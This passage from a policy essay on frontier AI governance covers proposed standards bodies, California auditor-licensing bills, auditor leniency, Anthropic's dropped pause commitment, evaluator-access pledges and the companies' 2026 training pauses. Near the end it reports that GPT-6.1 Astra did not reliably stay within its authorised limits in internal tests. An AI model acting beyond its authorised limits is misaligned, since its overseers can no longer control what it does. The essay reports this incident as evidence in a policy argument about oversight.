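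Hassabis wanted the standards body working before the end of 2026. Three days after he published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan modeled on FINRA, developed with Treasury Secretary Bessent's involvement. The administration produced the voluntary accord in September and the Super Intelligence Force in October. By early December there was no public sign that a standards body would open by Hassabis's deadline, though the Force could still recommend one in its February report.

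### Letting developers choose their auditor

The first draft of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. Developers could have chosen whether to seek a certificate and from which organisation. A certificate would have given them some protection against lawsuits over injuries the model caused.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the general case for such a system. It argues that a single government regulator is also open to capture, by other groups as well as the AI industry. Doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies might press the regulator to protect them from competition by AI. The paper adds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep out competitors.

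Several licensed organisations would be harder for any one group to capture than a single regulator. But they would compete for developers' business, and might win it most easily by offering lenient tests. Stein and colleagues conclude from research on auditing that auditors selected by a company have a reason to be lenient so that it selects them again. The attorney general could revoke a licence, but would first have to recognise a bad certificate. The state would therefore still need people who could check a sample of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

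Another California bill, AB 1405, would have required people who carry out AI audits under state law to register with a state agency, and would have given the public a way to report misconduct. Registration makes it easier to trace a dishonest auditor, but it does not show that an auditor is competent, and it leaves open whether the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor.

### How companies' own promises have held up

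Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

Anthropic argues that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to less careful ones. The argument has some force, because only the company that pauses loses customers and time, while everyone shares the benefit. But it also shows why a promise to pause is weak. Competition was already intense in 2023, and the company dropped its promise as models were approaching the abilities it was meant to cover. It didn't need anyone's permission to do so.

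In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to control its pace. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic had offered METR such access before this pledge, and METR's 11 weeks there suggest that evaluators inside a company can find things that a short test before release would miss.

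The value of the pledges will depend on whether their terms let evaluators see unreleased models, keep their access after an unwelcome report and publish without the company's approval. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it needed the company's approval to publish.

The White House accord added Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI to the companies making promises, which include board supervision. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no legal penalty. If each company appoints its own auditor, the outside audits will have the same weakness as audits under Gujarat's old rule.

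One possible route to enforcement is American law against deceiving consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes acted against firms that broke public promises about privacy or security. According to Infobae, the FTC has sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for information about security incidents and privacy policies. A company might therefore take more care with a specific public promise than with a vague one, but the risk of enforcement also gives it a reason to keep its promises vague.

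The companies' conduct in 2026 was in some ways better than their written commitments. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause, and it later shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

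No law required these decisions, which delayed the companies' work and probably cost them money. Anthropic's came six months after it had dropped its promise to pause, so the wording of its policy was a poor guide to what it would do. Several of the pauses, however, followed accidents that had already embarrassed the companies. Such restraint still has some value, but it cannot prevent the first accident.

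The companies also decided how long to wait. OpenAI said in September that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and in November it put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale. SecureBio tested the model before the release, but OpenAI alone decided when the model was ready.
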